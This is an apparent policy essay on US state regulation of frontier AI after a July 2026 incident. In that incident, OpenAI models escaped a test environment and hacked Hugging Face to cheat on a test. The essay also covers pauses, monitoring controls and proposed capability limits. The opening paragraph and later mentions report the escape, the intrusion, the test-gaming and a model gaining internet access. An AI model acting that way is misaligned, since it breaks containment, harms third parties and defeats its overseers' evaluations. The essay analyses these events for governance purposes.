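In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to look for answers that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 hostile actions, according to a letter to Altman posted by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

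None of this triggered a duty under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. This is a serious gap, because SB 53 requires reports mainly when an incident injures people or threatens to, and a model that hacks another company during a test may not injure anyone.

Fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, acted anyway and signed the August 3 letter. None of their states had a frontier law, so they cited consumer protection and privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running tests of that kind until it could control them. Six of the fifteen were among the eight who sued OpenAI in October.

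California opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had subpoenaed the company for evidence and was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

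SB 53 doesn't ban dangerous testing, so Bonta's case over the testing itself has to rest largely on general law such as public nuisance, a doctrine much older than SB 53. The strongest enforcement against a frontier developer so far has come mostly from laws that no AI preemption bill now before Congress would affect.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own practices and the state checking them. The report adds that California still has to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and July is a good example of why. The state is building some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

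### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. In September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that could assess AI risks. He said OpenAI had changed its mind about some of the bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

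Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" that smaller developers can't afford to cross. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had used the argument about small firms against state rules a year earlier. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing less than a year before to overturn most state AI laws.

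These objections are fair, but the request still has value. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a developer that asks for a rule can't easily tell a court or Congress later that the rule is unworkable. That helps state laws last, at least while the company still has an interest in them.

### Pauses and new controls

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework. New monitoring increased the compute needed for the work it covered by about 20%. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

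After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the controls the company has added since.

- **During research**, frontier training runs without live internet access, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
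- **Before wider use**, a model has to pass a review when it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.
- **During use**, OpenAI monitors most activity, including all internal work in which a model uses tools.

OpenAI also now asks for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, describes them as an aspiration and says the company can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

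No federal rule required any of this. The voluntary testing in Trump's June order takes place shortly before release, but the models that caused the trouble in July were far from release.

### Limits that companies would set together

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes limits that could rise as safety methods improve, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each step. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

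The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned a probability of 37% to the correct fragment of text. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%. A limit would be a loss that no company's model could go below until its safeguards were good enough.

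Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with his company's own figures and two objections, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The first was that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic. The second was that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which OpenAI's essays don't mention.

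His objections seem right to me, and they also make the computing thresholds in state laws look better than critics admit. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but officials can count it without seeing a company's private code, and the state thresholds include computation used for further training.

State law could also give an agreed limit some force. If OpenAI wrote the limit into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, California could fine the company for crossing it without first changing the document. A limit written only into the Preparedness Framework would be voluntary.

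### Law, reputation and fear of the models

Fines are too small to explain OpenAI's pauses. The company's revenue from April to June 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to an article on the August pause in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Liu, 2026). At that rate, it takes in SB 53's maximum fine for a violation in about 20 minutes. Lawsuits and investigations are a bigger threat. The attorneys general wrote to Altman two weeks before he announced the August pause, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to legal pressure and how much to alarm at what the models had done.

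Reputation is a weaker restraint than it looks because outsiders can see little of what a company does. Liu reports that sceptics asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI confirm whether it had met its own requirements. Some suspected that a safety pause could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. But OpenAI paused while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, so it had something to lose, which makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely.

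The order of events is the best evidence that fear of their own models drives companies' safety decisions. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, when the risks were mostly forecasts, and tightened its practices in 2026, after its models had broken into another company. Federal policy on frontier safety changed direction several times between those dates, and company conduct didn't follow it closely. But fear doesn't affect all companies equally. The large developers are all subject to SB 53 and operate under the same president, yet in August 2026 OpenAI paused, Anthropic did not, and xAI still had its minimal framework. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether anyone believed xAI would do it voluntarily.

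Law matters most for companies that are not restrained by reputation or fear, but SB 53 currently requires very little of them. OpenAI has committed to assessing its California framework at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, so its first assessment is due by January 1, 2027, the day New York's and Illinois's laws take effect.
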